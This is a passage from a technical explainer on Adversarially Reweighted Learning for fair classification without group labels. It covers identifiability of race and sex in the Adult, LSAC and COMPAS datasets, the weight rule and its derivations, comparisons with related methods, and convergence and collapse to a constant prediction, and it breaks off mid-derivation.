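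Two groups may differ only in their features. For example, low scores may be more common in one group, but people with the same score are equally likely to repay in either group. The best prediction for both groups is then $p$, and ordinary training will find it if there is enough data. Reweighting cannot help either group, and weights that depend on the class label could do harm by moving predictions away from $p$. Reweighting an unrestricted classifier is useful only if people with the same features have different chances of a positive outcome depending on their group.

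ARL's weights would be unnecessary for an unrestricted classifier if the features revealed everyone's group perfectly, because people with the same features would always belong to the same group and the classifier could serve each group separately. If the features reveal groups only partly, the weights help one group at the expense of people in other groups who have the same features. For example, the lender who approves everyone with a score between 30 and 50 also approves 180 people from the large group who will not repay.

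The argument is weaker for real classifiers, which have limited flexibility and data. For example, a straight line cannot follow the boundaries of both colours in the scatter plot, so even weights based on position alone would move the line.

### Testing whether race and sex are identifiable

To test their premise, Lahoti and colleagues trained a linear model to predict each person's race and sex from the other features and the class label. They concluded that Adult and LSAC have "significant correlations" with the protected groups, while the groups in COMPAS are harder to identify. They report the model's accuracy but not the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. The last two columns of the table are a separate check calculated from published group sizes, not taken from their paper.

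| Dataset | Attribute | Reported accuracy | Always guessing the larger group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Adult | Sex | 0.84 | 0.68 | +0.16 |
| LSAC | Race | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| LSAC | Sex | 0.58 | 0.56 | +0.02 |
| COMPAS | Race | 0.61 | 0.60 | +0.01 |
| COMPAS | Sex | 0.78 | 0.81 | −0.03 |

For Adult, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists 9.2 people in the larger racial group for each person in the smaller one, and 2.08 men for each woman. *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty* (2022) describes the LSAC students as 88.2% White, 6% Black and 56% male. For COMPAS, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts 3,696 Black and 2,454 White defendants in one sample, and 4,997 men among 6,172 people in another. These versions of the data may differ slightly from those Lahoti and colleagues used,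 so a difference of a percentage point or two means little.

Only sex in the Adult data can clearly be predicted better than by guessing, and for a fairly trivial reason: Adult has a column for family relationships, with values such as "husband" and "wife". *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes an experiment on credit card data that kept marital status as a feature because, unlike in Adult, it does not directly reveal a person's sex.

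The results for race depend on how the groups are defined. The table compares White people with Black people because Lahoti and colleagues list only these two races among their protected groups. If the task were to tell White people from everyone else, always guessing the larger group would score 85.5% on Adult, where *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) puts the non-White share at 14.5%, and about 88% on LSAC. The linear model would beat guessing on both datasets, but on COMPAS it would do worse than guessing, which would score 66%. If the task were to tell Black people from everyone else, guessing would score about 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC, but only 51% on COMPAS. Race would then be easiest to identify on COMPAS, the opposite of what Lahoti and colleagues concluded.

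Accuracy is also a poor measure of how much can be learned from the data about a small group. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) reports that 92.1% of White law students in its version of LSAC passed the bar exam, compared with 72.3% of non-White students. Non-White students made up 16% of the total but, at these pass rates, about 40% of those who failed. The exam result, which is the class label, is therefore quite informative about race. But most of those who failed were still White, so a model predicting race from the exam result alone would guess "White" for everybody and be no more accurate than one that had learned nothing. Lahoti and colleagues avoided accuracy in their main experiments for this reason.

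The reported accuracies do not show whether race is identifiable in any of the three datasets. They also cannot explain why ARL did better on some datasets than on others. Lahoti and colleagues note that ARL improved results on Adult and LSAC, where they considered the groups identifiable, but not on COMPAS. Yet on LSAC the linear model was hardly better than guessing at predicting either race or sex.

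### The reviewers' objection about COMPAS

Another NeurIPS reviewer found the COMPAS result "not only surprising but also concerning". The reviewer argued that race should be easy to identify in this data, because prior records and arrests are known to be racially biased. If it was not identifiable there, the same might be true in many of the applications that matter most. The reviewer also asked how anyone could tell whether the identifiable groups in a given application would include the ones they were concerned about.

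The area chair recommended acceptance but told Lahoti and colleagues that explaining why race was not identifiable in COMPAS was "of critical importance", because so many researchers use the dataset as a benchmark. They respond in a footnote in the final paper, writing that they had not formally studied the question, that an accuracy of 0.61 is consistent with earlier work, and that they believe the demographic signals in the data are too weak to predict the groups well.

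ProPublica's counts support the claim that the signal is weak. Of the Black and White defendants with a new arrest within two years, 66% were Black, compared with 55% of those without one. But the footnote omits the reason the signal is weak, which the area chair had asked for. It also omits the score for guessing, which might have changed the discussion, because by that standard race was no more identifiable in Adult or LSAC than in COMPAS.

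A lender without group labels cannot test how well its other data predict group membership. To do so, it would need at least a sample of customers who had volunteered the information. Evidence from another dataset is not a good substitute, because the result depends on which features were recorded. For example, sex would be harder to identify in a version of the Adult dataset without the column for family relationships.

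### Finding errors without finding the group

ARL's adversary only has to find where the loss is high, which may be much easier than predicting anyone's race or sex. In the lending example, the best rule for predicting group membership from the score and the class label assigns the 20 people who scored between 30 and 50 and repaid to the small group, and everyone else to the large group. This rule is right for 920 of the 1,000 borrowers, while always predicting "large group" would be right for 900. By the standard of the table, the small group is barely identifiable. Yet the same rule finds all of the lender's errors, which all concern members of that group.

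A better test of the premise would therefore measure how well a function of the features and class label predicts high loss on new examples, and what share of the high-loss examples belongs to the worst-off protected group. The accuracy of group prediction does not measure either of these.

Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that they can guarantee nothing for a group if the features and class labels contain no signal about who belongs to it. But such a group cannot do worse than others on average loss or AUC. For example, if a group makes up 10% of the people at every combination of features and class label, its average loss and AUC are the same as everyone else's under any classifier that uses those features. The group could still be worse off in ways these measures miss if its recorded outcomes were wrong more often than other people's.

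A group that is spread evenly over the features but not over the class labels is a more serious case. The small group in the lending example is like this, since it makes up a tenth of the borrowers at every score. The class label was enough there because nobody else with a score between 30 and 50 repaid. If 15% of the large group's members in that range (27 people) had also repaid, the function would pick out 47 borrowers, fewer than half of them from the small group. Extra weight would still lower the cut-off and help the small group, but the adversary could not give its members more weight than the other 27.

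The region with the highest loss may also have little to do with the worst-off group. Suppose a factory closes and 60 members of the large group with scores above 50 fail to repay. They too form an identifiable group, "scored above 50, and did not repay". If the adversary gives them enough extra weight, the cut-off rises, and with each additional point one more borrower in the small group who would have repaid is refused a loan. Max-min fairness between the two groups would have required a lower cut-off. The definition of identifiability does not mention protected groups, so it does not favour the 20 borrowers below the cut-off over the 60 above it.

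A group can be easy to identify without being badly served by the model. Sex in the Adult data is the easiest attribute in the table to identify, but under ordinary training Lahoti and colleagues measured the same AUC, 0.882, for women and men. The AUC was higher for Black people (0.919) than for White people (0.894). By this measure, neither women as a whole nor Black people as a whole needed help, although Black women had the lowest AUC of the four groups defined by race and sex, at 0.875.

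## How the adversary sets weights and the classifier responds

In the max-min game between known groups, one player assigned a weight to each group. ARL has no groups to list, so a function sets the weights instead. The learner, with parameters $\theta$, predicts the class label from the features. The adversary, with parameters $\phi$, takes an example's features and class label and returns its example weight $\lambda$. Lahoti and colleagues train both on one objective, which the learner lowers and the adversary raises:

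$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\phi}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(h_\theta(x_i),y_i)$$

The loss $\ell$ is cross-entropy. A single function sets all the weights, so a simple adversary can rarely raise the weight of one person the classifier predicts badly without also raising the weights of people with similar records.

### The weight rule

If nothing restricted the weights, the objective would have no maximum, since doubling every weight would double it. The adversary therefore produces a score $f_i$ between 0 and 1 for each example, and a fixed rule turns the scores into weights:

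$$\lambda_i = 1+\frac{n f_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j}$$

Dividing by the total score keeps the weights finite. The second terms of the weights always add up to $n$, so the adversary can only raise one weight by lowering others. Lahoti and colleagues also divide by the total because very large weights can cause exploding gradients, where the updates grow so large that training breaks down.

The scores come from a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so no weight can be negative. If an example had a negative weight, the learner could lower the objective by predicting that example worse. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the learner could keep lowering the objective this way indefinitely.

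The adversary's weight formula divides each example's score by the average score and adds 1, so every example has a weight of at least 1 and stays in the training. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) has no such minimum and ignores every example whose loss is below its threshold. Lahoti and colleagues describe the formula as centring the scores and adding 1, but centring would mean subtracting the average rather than dividing by it.

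The rule allows weights as large as $n+1$, which an example would get if it had all the score. With DRO, the developer limits how narrowly training can focus by choosing the size of the smallest group to protect. ARL has no such setting, so only the adversary's simplicity and the course of training keep the weight from concentrating on a few examples.

Here is the rule applied to a made-up batch of four people. The scores add up to 1, so each person's weight is 1 plus four times their score.

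| Person | Loss | Score $f$ | Weight $\lambda$ | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.14 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.54 |
| D | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 6.12 |
| Total | 2.4 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 7.08 |

Gradients, rather than loss values, determine how the learner updates. With cross-entropy, an example's push on the learner's output is proportional to 1 minus the probability the learner gave to the correct class. Person D accounts for 61% of the total push in ordinary training and 77% with these weights.

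### One round of training

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a batch of examples.
2. Run the learner on their features and compute each example's loss.
3. Run the adversary on their features and class labels to get the scores.
4. Divide each score by the batch's average score and add 1. This is the weight rule with the batch in place of the whole dataset.
5. Hold the weights fixed and change the learner's parameters slightly to lower the weighted loss.
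6. Hold the losses fixed and change the adversary's parameters slightly to raise the weighted loss.

After training, the developer discards the adversary. The classifier needs only the features, so it can be used on new applicants, whose class labels are still unknown.

Lahoti and colleagues describe no warm-up period in which the learner trains alone. Jin, Ju and colleagues (2022) use one in *Adversarial Reweighting for Speaker Verification Fairness*, which adapts ARL to software that checks whether a voice belongs to an enrolled speaker. They first train the learner "for a sufficient number of epochs", then alternate between the two, updating the adversary first in each round. A warm-up makes sense because an untrained two-class learner gives nearly everybody a probability of about 0.5. All the losses are then close to 0.69, so an adversary that starts immediately is mostly responding to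 noise.

In Lahoti and colleagues' experiments, the learner is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. The adversary is a simpler, linear model that passes a weighted sum of the features and the class label through a sigmoid. They allow for deeper adversaries but found that the linear one worked best on these small datasets. They gave the baseline models more hidden units to compensate for the adversary's extra parameters.

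They tried batch sizes from 32 to 512 and learning rates from 0.001 to 5, and chose the combination with the best overall AUC in cross-validation. Performance depends heavily on these settings. In a student blog post, *Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, Fihey and Messin report that the released code lacked the tuned values and that its defaults gave an AUC of 0.497 on Adult, no better than chance.

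The batch size also affects the weights directly, because step 4 gives every batch the same average weight. Suppose the adversary gives a score of 1 to a region with 1% of the data and almost 0 to everyone else. Over the whole dataset, the rule would give that region all the extra weight. But only about 28% of batches of 32 include anyone from it. In the other batches, the extra weight goes to whoever has the highest of the tiny scores. Small batches may therefore protect a small group much less than the objective implies, a side effect that Lahoti and colleagues do not discuss.

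Jin and colleagues had to change the adversary's inputs. Because voice recordings vary in length, they gave the adversary the learner's internal summary of each recording. The system also has to work for speakers who were not in the training data, so in two of their three versions they clustered the training speakers by similarity and used the cluster number in place of the class label. The best of these versions lowered the error rate from 1.39% to 1.25% for men, the worse-served group, and from 0.69% to 0.67% for women.

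### What the learner minimises

The weight rule has two consequences that Lahoti and colleagues do not spell out. Both are derivations from the formula, not experimental findings.

The first concerns the learner. The weights always add up to $2n$, so they average 2. Substituting the rule into the objective and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lambda_i\ell_i=\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i}_{\text{average loss}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sum_i f_i\ell_i}{\sum_i f_i}}_{F}$$

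where $F$ is the average loss with each example counted in proportion to its score. In the batch of four, the average loss is 0.6 and $F$ is 1.17. Together they make 1.77, which is 7.08 divided by 4.

ARL adds a worst-case term to ordinary training. If the adversary learns nothing and gives everyone the same score, every weight is 2 and the learner trains as usual with a doubled step size. Lahoti and colleagues write that a perfect adversary would put all the weight on regions with significant errors. But their rule spreads half the weight evenly over everyone, so the adversary can direct only the other half.

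The average-loss term pulls the solution away from max-min fairness. In Mohri and colleagues' example of two groups with identical features, ordinary training gave class 1 a probability of 0.75, and the max-min solution was 0.5. An ARL adversary that could see only the groups would put its score on the worse-off group. The learner would then predict 0.625, halfway between the two solutions, which would lower that group's loss from 0.84 to 0.73.

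Lahoti and colleagues tested a variant whose adversary saw only race and sex, and called its objective "very similar" to that of Mohri and colleagues. On Adult, it raised AUC(minority) only from 0.875 to 0.879. An adversary that also saw the class label reached 0.907, and the standard version, which sees the features and the class label but neither race nor sex, reached 0.942. Adding the class label to race and sex did not help the smallest group on LSAC, where AUC(minority) was 0.846 without the label and 0.845 with it, although Lahoti and colleagues say that adding it improved results for every group on every dataset. Both LSAC scores are higher than the standard version's 0.832.

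The formula also gives an upper bound on average loss, as DRO does, but for fewer groups. If the adversary can give a score of 1 to everyone in a group and 0 to everyone else, it can make $F$ at least as high as that group's average loss. So when the adversary maximizes $F$, no such group has an average loss above $F$. This bound isn't guaranteed for groups that the adversary cannot separate in this way.

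### The threshold that a reviewer could not find

Lahoti and colleagues describe the adversary's task as finding regions where the loss is at least $\epsilon$. A NeurIPS reviewer pointed out that the objective contains no such threshold. Lahoti and colleagues reply in the paper that they do not set $\epsilon$ explicitly, and that training leads to higher scores in regions of higher loss.

The second derivation shows that the weight rule supplies a threshold anyway. The average-loss term doesn't depend on the scores, so the adversary can only raise the objective through $F$. Differentiating $F$ with respect to one score gives

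$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial f_i}=\frac{\ell_i-F}{\sum_j f_j}$$

Raising an example's score therefore raises the objective exactly when its loss is greater than $F$. In the batch of four, $F$ is 1.17, so the adversary can increase the objective by raising person D's score and lowering the other three.

This threshold rises as the adversary shifts weight to D. If the scores change to 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8, D's weight rises to 4.2 and the threshold to 1.49. An adversary that could set each score separately would continue until D had all the extra weight, at a threshold of 1.8. The learner lowers the threshold by reducing D's loss. If the scores stay as they are in the table while D's loss falls to 0.4 and A's rises to 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.37, and the adversary now gains most by raising A's score. This back-and-forth may or may not converge.

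A real adversary cannot set scores separately, because its parameters are shared. For the linear adversary, with $z_i$ standing for the features and class label of example $i$, the gradient for its coefficients is

$$\frac{1}{\sum_j f_j}\sum_i(\ell_i-F)\,f_i(1-f_i)\,z_i$$

Each step moves the coefficients towards the characteristics of people with losses above the threshold and away from those of people below it. Someone just below the threshold can still gain weight by resembling people above it. The factor $f_i(1-f_i)$ is almost zero for scores near 0 or 1, so people with such scores have little influence on the next step.

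How finely the adversary can divide the data affects which cut-off the learner chooses. In the lending example, suppose each error has a loss of 1 and the adversary can mark any 20-point band of scores within one class, such as people who scored 30 to 50 and repaid. At a cut-off of 50, the classifier misjudges everyone in that group, so $F$ is 1. At 40, it misjudges half of them and half of those in the same band who did not repay, so $F$ is 0.5. The learner's total is 1.02 at a cut-off of 50 and 0.60 at 40, which is its best cut-off and also the max-min answer. An adversary that could mark any range of scores would lead to a worse result, because at every cut-off it could find a range in which all the predictions were wrong. $F$ would always be 1, so the learner would return to the cut-off with the fewest errors, which is 50.

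### The weights ARL learned on the Adult data

Lahoti and colleagues plotted the example weights that ARL learned on Adult and found two clusters, one near 1 and one near 4. They report the clustering as an observation, but the weight rule explains much of it. If the adversary gives a score of 1 to a share $q$ of the data and 0 to the rest, the average score is $q$. The marked examples then have a weight of

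$$\lambda = 1+\frac{1}{q}$$

and the others a weight of 1. A weight of 4 means that $q$ is one third. This value is also a ceiling: no score exceeds 1, so no weight can exceed 1 plus one over the average score. Weights that bunch up against the ceiling would end abruptly there, which may answer another reviewer, who asked about a "sharp dropoff" in one of the figures.

The plots separate people by their true class and the learner's prediction. Correctly classified people who earned $50,000 or less had weights of about 1, while misclassified people in both classes had higher weights. But people who earned more than $50,000 (the positive class) had high weights even when the learner classified them correctly. Lahoti and colleagues call this "an interesting side-effect" in which ARL learned to correct for the rarity of positive examples, which make up 23% of the data.

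If the adversary had marked only the positives, their weight would have been about 5.3. A weight of 4 is consistent with it also marking another tenth of the data, which fits the misclassified negatives. The plots suggest that the weights of misclassified negatives varied widely, since their curves are much lower and flatter than those for correctly classified negatives.

A linear adversary could hardly have picked out the misclassified examples more precisely. It adds up contributions from the features and the class label, so a feature that raises the score of a negative example also raises the score of a positive one. The negatives that the learner misclassifies are people who look like high earners, perhaps because they have degrees and work long hours. To give them high scores, the adversary has to put positive coefficients on those features. But these coefficients also favour the positives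 who look like high earners, whom the learner already classifies correctly. The adversary can then reach the misclassified positives only through a large coefficient on the class label, which gives nearly all positives high scores.

This makes it hard to accept Lahoti and colleagues' explanation of why ARL often did better than inverse probability weighting (IPW), which weights each example by one over its group's frequency. They write that ARL raises the weight of a protected group's examples only where classifying them correctly takes much more model capacity. But the positives that the model already classified correctly also had high weights.

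The plots show separate curves for White women, White men, Black women and Black men, but Lahoti and colleagues do not report each group's average weight. A rough calculation suggests that Black women, the smallest group, had one of the lowest. If positives weigh 4 and negatives 1, the average is 1.9 for men (about 30% positive), 1.3 for women (11%) and 1.2 for Black women (about 6%). Misclassified negatives would raise these averages, but more than a quarter of Black women would have to be misclassified negatives for their average to reach the overall average of 2. IPW instead gives the smallest group the largest weights.

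If ARL's weights were what helped Black women, they must therefore have done so by changing the balance between positives and negatives within the group. Giving positives a weight of 4 and negatives a weight of 1 raises the positives' share of the group's total weight from 6% to 20%. The gains may therefore come simply from class balancing.

Lahoti and colleagues also varied the share of women in the training data who earned more than $50,000 (the positives). When it was 10%, the positive women had much higher average weights than the negative ones. As the share rose, the weights of the positives fell and those of the negatives rose. This pattern is expected from the threshold. At a 10% share, a learner that based its predictions for women only on that share would give each woman a 10% chance of being positive, for a loss of 2.30 on the positives and 0.11 on the negatives. At 50%, both losses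 would be 0.69, so they would not lead the adversary to favour either class.

Lahoti and colleagues say that this adjustment helps explain why ARL improves overall AUC. The experiment shows that the weights follow the class balance, but it doesn't test whether the adjustment causes the improvement in AUC.

Weights like these also shift the learner's predictions away from the true probabilities. Under the previous section's formula for an unrestricted classifier, weights of 4 and 1 turn a true chance of 20% into a prediction of 50%. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the classifier would label anyone with a true chance above 20% as a high earner. A lender would need to recalibrate such predictions before using them to price loans.

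### Methods that look similar

*Focal loss*, which Lahoti and colleagues list among their inspirations, also gives more weight to difficult examples, but it uses no second model. It multiplies each example's loss by a factor that shrinks as the prediction improves, commonly the square of 1 minus the probability given to the correct class. Someone earning above $50,000 to whom the classifier gave a 90% chance of earning that much would have a factor of 0.01, whereas ARL gave such people weights near 4. The factor depends only on the example's own loss, so a person with a wrong class label gets the same factor as a person from a region of the data where the classifier does poorly, if their losses are equal. ARL may give the second person more weight because similar people also have high losses.

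*Boosting* also raises the weights of misclassified examples. AdaBoost, its classic form, trains a series of simple classifiers, each on data reweighted towards the mistakes of those before it, and combines their predictions into a final one. ARL trains a single classifier throughout, and its adversary does not contribute to the final prediction.

*BLIND* (2022) is the closest to a reverse of ARL. Like ARL, it needs no group labels and trains a second model alongside the main one, but its second model predicts where the main model will succeed. Training then lowers the weight of those examples, on the theory that predictable success is a sign of a biased shortcut. Apart from the step size, only relative weights matter, so lowering the weight of predictable successes resembles raising the weight of predictable failures. However, the second model in *BLIND* is trained to predict accurately,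 while ARL's adversary is trained to make the weighted loss large.

The word "adversarial" in fairness research more often refers to the removal of group information. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*, worked on this approach three years before Beutel co-wrote the ARL paper. One network turns the features into an internal representation $z$, a second predicts the class label $y$ from it, and an adversary guesses the group label $s$. Petrović, Nikolić and colleagues (2020), in *FAIR*, write a version of the objective as

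$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\alpha\log P_\psi(s\mid z)-\log P_\phi(y\mid z)\big]$$

The adversary, with parameters $\psi$, raises the probability it assigns to the correct group. The other two networks lower that probability while keeping $y$ predictable, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between these aims. Two widely used software packages, AIF360 and Fairlearn, offer variants. In AIF360's version, the adversary predicts the group from the model's predictions. According to Fairlearn's *Adversarial Mitigation*, such models can be difficult to train.

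Training an adversary to guess group membership requires group labels to check its guesses. This approach also treats the link between group membership and the other data as a problem to fix. ARL relies on that link, and its adversary doesn't guess group membership.

The method that Petrović and colleagues propose, also called FAIR, sounds even more like ARL because an adversarial process sets example weights. It uses three networks, which predict the class label, predict the group label, and set a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The simplest version solves

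$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \max_{\psi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[w_\theta(x)\,\big(\alpha\log P_\psi(s\mid x)-\log P_\phi(y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here the weighting network, with parameters $\theta$, works with the classifier to lower the objective. It reduces an example's weight when the bracket is positive, which means the loss on the class label is more than $\alpha$ times the loss on the group label. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the networks give a person's true group a probability of 0.9 and their true class 0.2, the group loss is 0.11 and the class loss is 1.61, so the weight moves towards 0. ARL would tend to raise the weight of such a badly classified example. Petrović and colleagues regard examples that reveal the group but are little help in predicting the outcome as a source of unfairness, whereas ARL treats badly predicted people as those the classifier still has to learn to predict well.

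The name "adversarial reweighting" also refers to a method that requires group labels. In *Adversarial Reweighting Guided by Wasserstein Distance for Bias Mitigation*, Zhao, Fabbrizzi and colleagues (2023) lower the weight of majority-group examples according to their distance from the minority group.

A newer method without group labels, *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025), does not weight examples. It learns to divide the population into parts and trains a separate classifier for each, so that, ideally, improving predictions for one part does not worsen them for the others. It would not help in the lending example, because borrowers from both groups with a score of 40 would be in the same part and get the same decision.

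## Convergence, the adversary's capacity and collapse to a constant prediction

Ideally, ARL's alternating steps lead to an equilibrium, where neither the learner nor the adversary can gain by changing its own parameters. Lahoti and colleagues do not prove that this happens, and no general guarantee exists for two neural networks. An equilibrium can also be undesirable, because the learner's best response to a powerful enough adversary is to give everyone the same prediction.

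### A game that never settles

Suppose the data fall into two regions of equal size, A and B, and whatever the learner gains in one it loses in the other. The loss is $1+\theta$ in A and $1-\theta$ in B, and the learner controls $\theta$. The adversary puts a share $(1+\phi)/2$ of the weight on A and the rest on B. The weighted loss is

$$\frac{1+\phi}{2}(1+\theta)+\frac{1-\phi}{2}(1-\theta)=1+\theta\phi$$

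At the equilibrium, both variables are 0, so the two regions have equal losses and equal weights. In each alternating round, the learner subtracts $\eta\phi$ from $\theta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the adversary then adds $\eta$ times the new $\theta$ to $\phi$. The table shows $(\theta,\phi)$ for $\eta = 1$. At the start, region A has a loss of 2 and all the weight.

| Round | Alternating steps | Simultaneous steps | Alternating, with $\theta^2/4$ added to the loss |
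|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (−0.50, 0.50) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (−2, 2) | (−0.75, −0.25) |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | (−4, 0) | (−0.13, −0.38) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (−4, −4) | (0.31, −0.06) |
| 5 | (1, 0) | (0, −8) | (0.22, 0.16) |
| 6 | (1, 1) | (8, −8) | (−0.05, 0.11) |

When the learner and adversary take alternating steps, the game returns to its starting point after six rounds. In round 3, region A has a loss of 0 and region B has a loss of 2, so which region has the higher loss depends on when the developer stops training. The average of $\theta$ over the cycle is 0, which is its equilibrium value.

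If both players move at once, each using the other's old value, they spiral outwards. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves both patterns for the objective $\theta\phi$, and also proves that the average of the alternating steps approaches the equilibrium. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a convergence rate of $1/T$ over $T$ rounds for a wider class of such games, those with an equilibrium in the interior of the permitted values. A NeurIPS reviewer of Lahoti and colleagues' paper asked whether ARL could train both networks jointly instead of alternately. Joint training would be worse in the $\theta\phi$ game, and *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) reports the same advantage for alternating steps across several gradient methods.

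If the learner and the adversary have different learning rates, their alternating steps stay bounded only while the product of the two rates is below 4, so raising the adversary's rate may require lowering the learner's.

ARL's minimum weight of 1 adds the unweighted average loss to the objective. This has no effect here because the average loss is 1 for every $\theta$. In most real problems the average loss has its own minimum, which can damp the cycle. The last column of the table shows that the same steps spiral inwards when the loss includes a small curved term.

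### What theory promises for neural networks

Convergence is easiest to prove when the learner's loss is convex and the adversary chooses the weights directly, because the weighted loss is then linear in the weights. The usual proof uses *regret*, the difference between a player's total result over all rounds and the total that the best single choice in hindsight would have given. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (2025) explains that the error of the averaged solution is at most the sum of the two players' average regrets, so the error shrinks towards zero if both averages do.

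ARL meets neither condition. The learner is a neural network, so its loss is not convex in its parameters. The adversary's objective is not concave in its parameters, even when the adversary is linear. The adversary passes its output through a sigmoid and divides by the average score, so for fixed losses its objective stays bounded however large its coefficients become, and a bounded function of unrestricted parameters cannot be concave unless it is constant.

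Games without this structure may have no equilibrium, and *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) proves that checking whether one exists is NP-hard. A more modest aim is an approximate local equilibrium, where neither player can gain much by a small change. Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, prove that finding even this is PPAD-hard, which makes it at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. They explain that minimising a single loss is easier because each sufficiently small step of gradient descent lowers the loss, so the process cannot return to an earlier point, whereas a game between two players has no quantity that always falls.

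These results concern the worst case, so they do not show that ARL fails on ordinary data. Over ten runs on Adult with different starting parameters, the standard deviation of overall AUC was 0.0009 for ARL and 0.0005 for ordinary training. For Black women, it was 0.013 for ARL and 0.024 for ordinary training. ARL's results on Adult were therefore repeatable, whether or not training had reached an equilibrium.

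### Learning rates, batches and stopping time

Lahoti and colleagues tuned the learning rate and batch size, but did not report what happens when one network learns faster than the other, when the weights are normalised over something other than a batch, or when training stops earlier or later. Work by Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig on two related methods provides evidence on these questions.

*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) proposes RP-DRO, the closer relative of ARL. A second network gives each example an output $f$, and the example's weight is $e^f$ divided by the sum of these values over the batch. A penalty, rather than a minimum weight, keeps the weights from becoming too unequal.

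In a toy problem with one common and one rare type of data, the adversary took several steps for each step of the classifier. Accuracy on the type the classifier handled worse fell as the adversary took more steps, and it fell further with larger adversaries. An adversary that gets close to its best response in every round can therefore lower this accuracy. The experiment compared equal with unequal numbers of steps. It did not compare simultaneous with alternating steps, so it does not settle the reviewer's question.

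They also varied the batch size on a set of film reviews in which an irrelevant word usually indicated the class. Accuracy for the worst-served group was 37.5% with batches of 4, 41.7% with 16 and 44.2% with 64, compared with 33.0% for ordinary training. The larger batches had standard deviations of up to 8 points over three runs, so it is reasonably clear only that very small batches work poorly. In a batch of one, every example gets the same weight whatever the adversary does, which amounts to ordinary training.

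Stopping time had the largest effect in experiments with P-DRO, the earlier method from *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021). On a version of the same film reviews, the checkpoint with the best average accuracy had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Using group labels to help choose the checkpoint raised that to 51%.

### How much capacity the adversary should have

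Lahoti and colleagues report that a linear adversary worked best on their datasets, but give no numbers for larger ones. One reviewer suspected that larger adversaries single out outliers instead of coherent regions, and asked, "Is this why linear performed best?" The reviewer suggested plotting the regions that adversaries of different sizes find, at least on toy data. Lahoti and colleagues did not include such plots in the final paper, though they acknowledge there that a more expressive adversary "runs the risk of overfitting to outliers". Li and colleagues also describe the linear adversary as ARL's defence against outliers.

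Some outliers are people with wrong class labels, but a powerful adversary can ruin a classifier even if every label is correct. Martinez and colleagues object that ARL guarantees neither that the adversary finds its best response nor that the groups it finds have a minimum size. They argue that, without a minimum size, an adversary that found its best response would reduce the learner to the *uniform classifier*, which gives every class the same probability for every input.

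### The critical group size

Suppose a developer wants to protect every group that makes up at least a share $\rho$ of the population, whatever its members have in common. Lemma 3.2 of Martinez and colleagues defines a critical size

$$\rho^*=|\mathcal{Y}|\;\mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\min_y p(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $p(y\mid x)$ is the share of people with features $x$ who belong to class $y$. If every class occurs at every $x$ and the loss is cross-entropy, the uniform classifier is the only solution for any $\rho$ up to $\rho^*$.

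The proof constructs a group on which no classifier can beat a uniform prediction. At each $x$, the group contains everyone in the rarest class and an equal number of people from each other class. Within this group, the features don't help predict the class, so the best prediction is uniform, with a loss of $\log|\mathcal{Y}|$. Any other classifier has a higher loss on this group, while the uniform classifier has the same loss on every group. If $\rho$ is smaller than $\rho^*$, the same argument works with a fraction of this group.

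For example, suppose there are 1,000 people and two classes, and 10% of the labels at every $x$ differ from the majority label. The critical group size is $2\times0.1=0.2$ of the population, so the group consists of the 100 people with the less common label and 100 of the others. Ordinary training gives the common label a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of 0.33 overall but 1.20 in this group. The uniform classifier gives each class a probability of 0.5 for everyone, so everyone has a loss of 0.69. This lowers the worst-off group's loss by 0.51 but more than doubles the average loss.

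For two classes, the critical size $\rho^*$ is twice the error rate of the best possible classifier, so reported accuracies give a rough estimate of it. Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 85% on Adult and 66% on COMPAS for a method that uses group labels. The best possible error rates are therefore probably no higher than 15% and 34%, which would make the critical size at most about 0.3 on Adult and 0.7 on COMPAS. Martinez and colleagues found that the worst group's loss on Adult reached that of the uniform classifier at a size of about 0.3. On COMPAS, their method stayed close to the uniform classifier even at a size of 0.4, which they thought might be due to noise.

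Li and colleagues report that the smallest of the four race and sex groups in the Adult dataset makes up 4.8% of the data. A developer who insisted on protecting every possible group of that size would, in theory, get a useless model.

### Why ARL's minimum weight does not prevent collapse

ARL gives every example a weight of at least 1. With two classes, this minimum does not prevent collapse to a constant prediction if the adversary is unrestricted and both labels occur at every $x$. The argument below is a derivation from the weight rule, not a published result.

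ARL's weights must be at least 1 and average 2. Consider the weights

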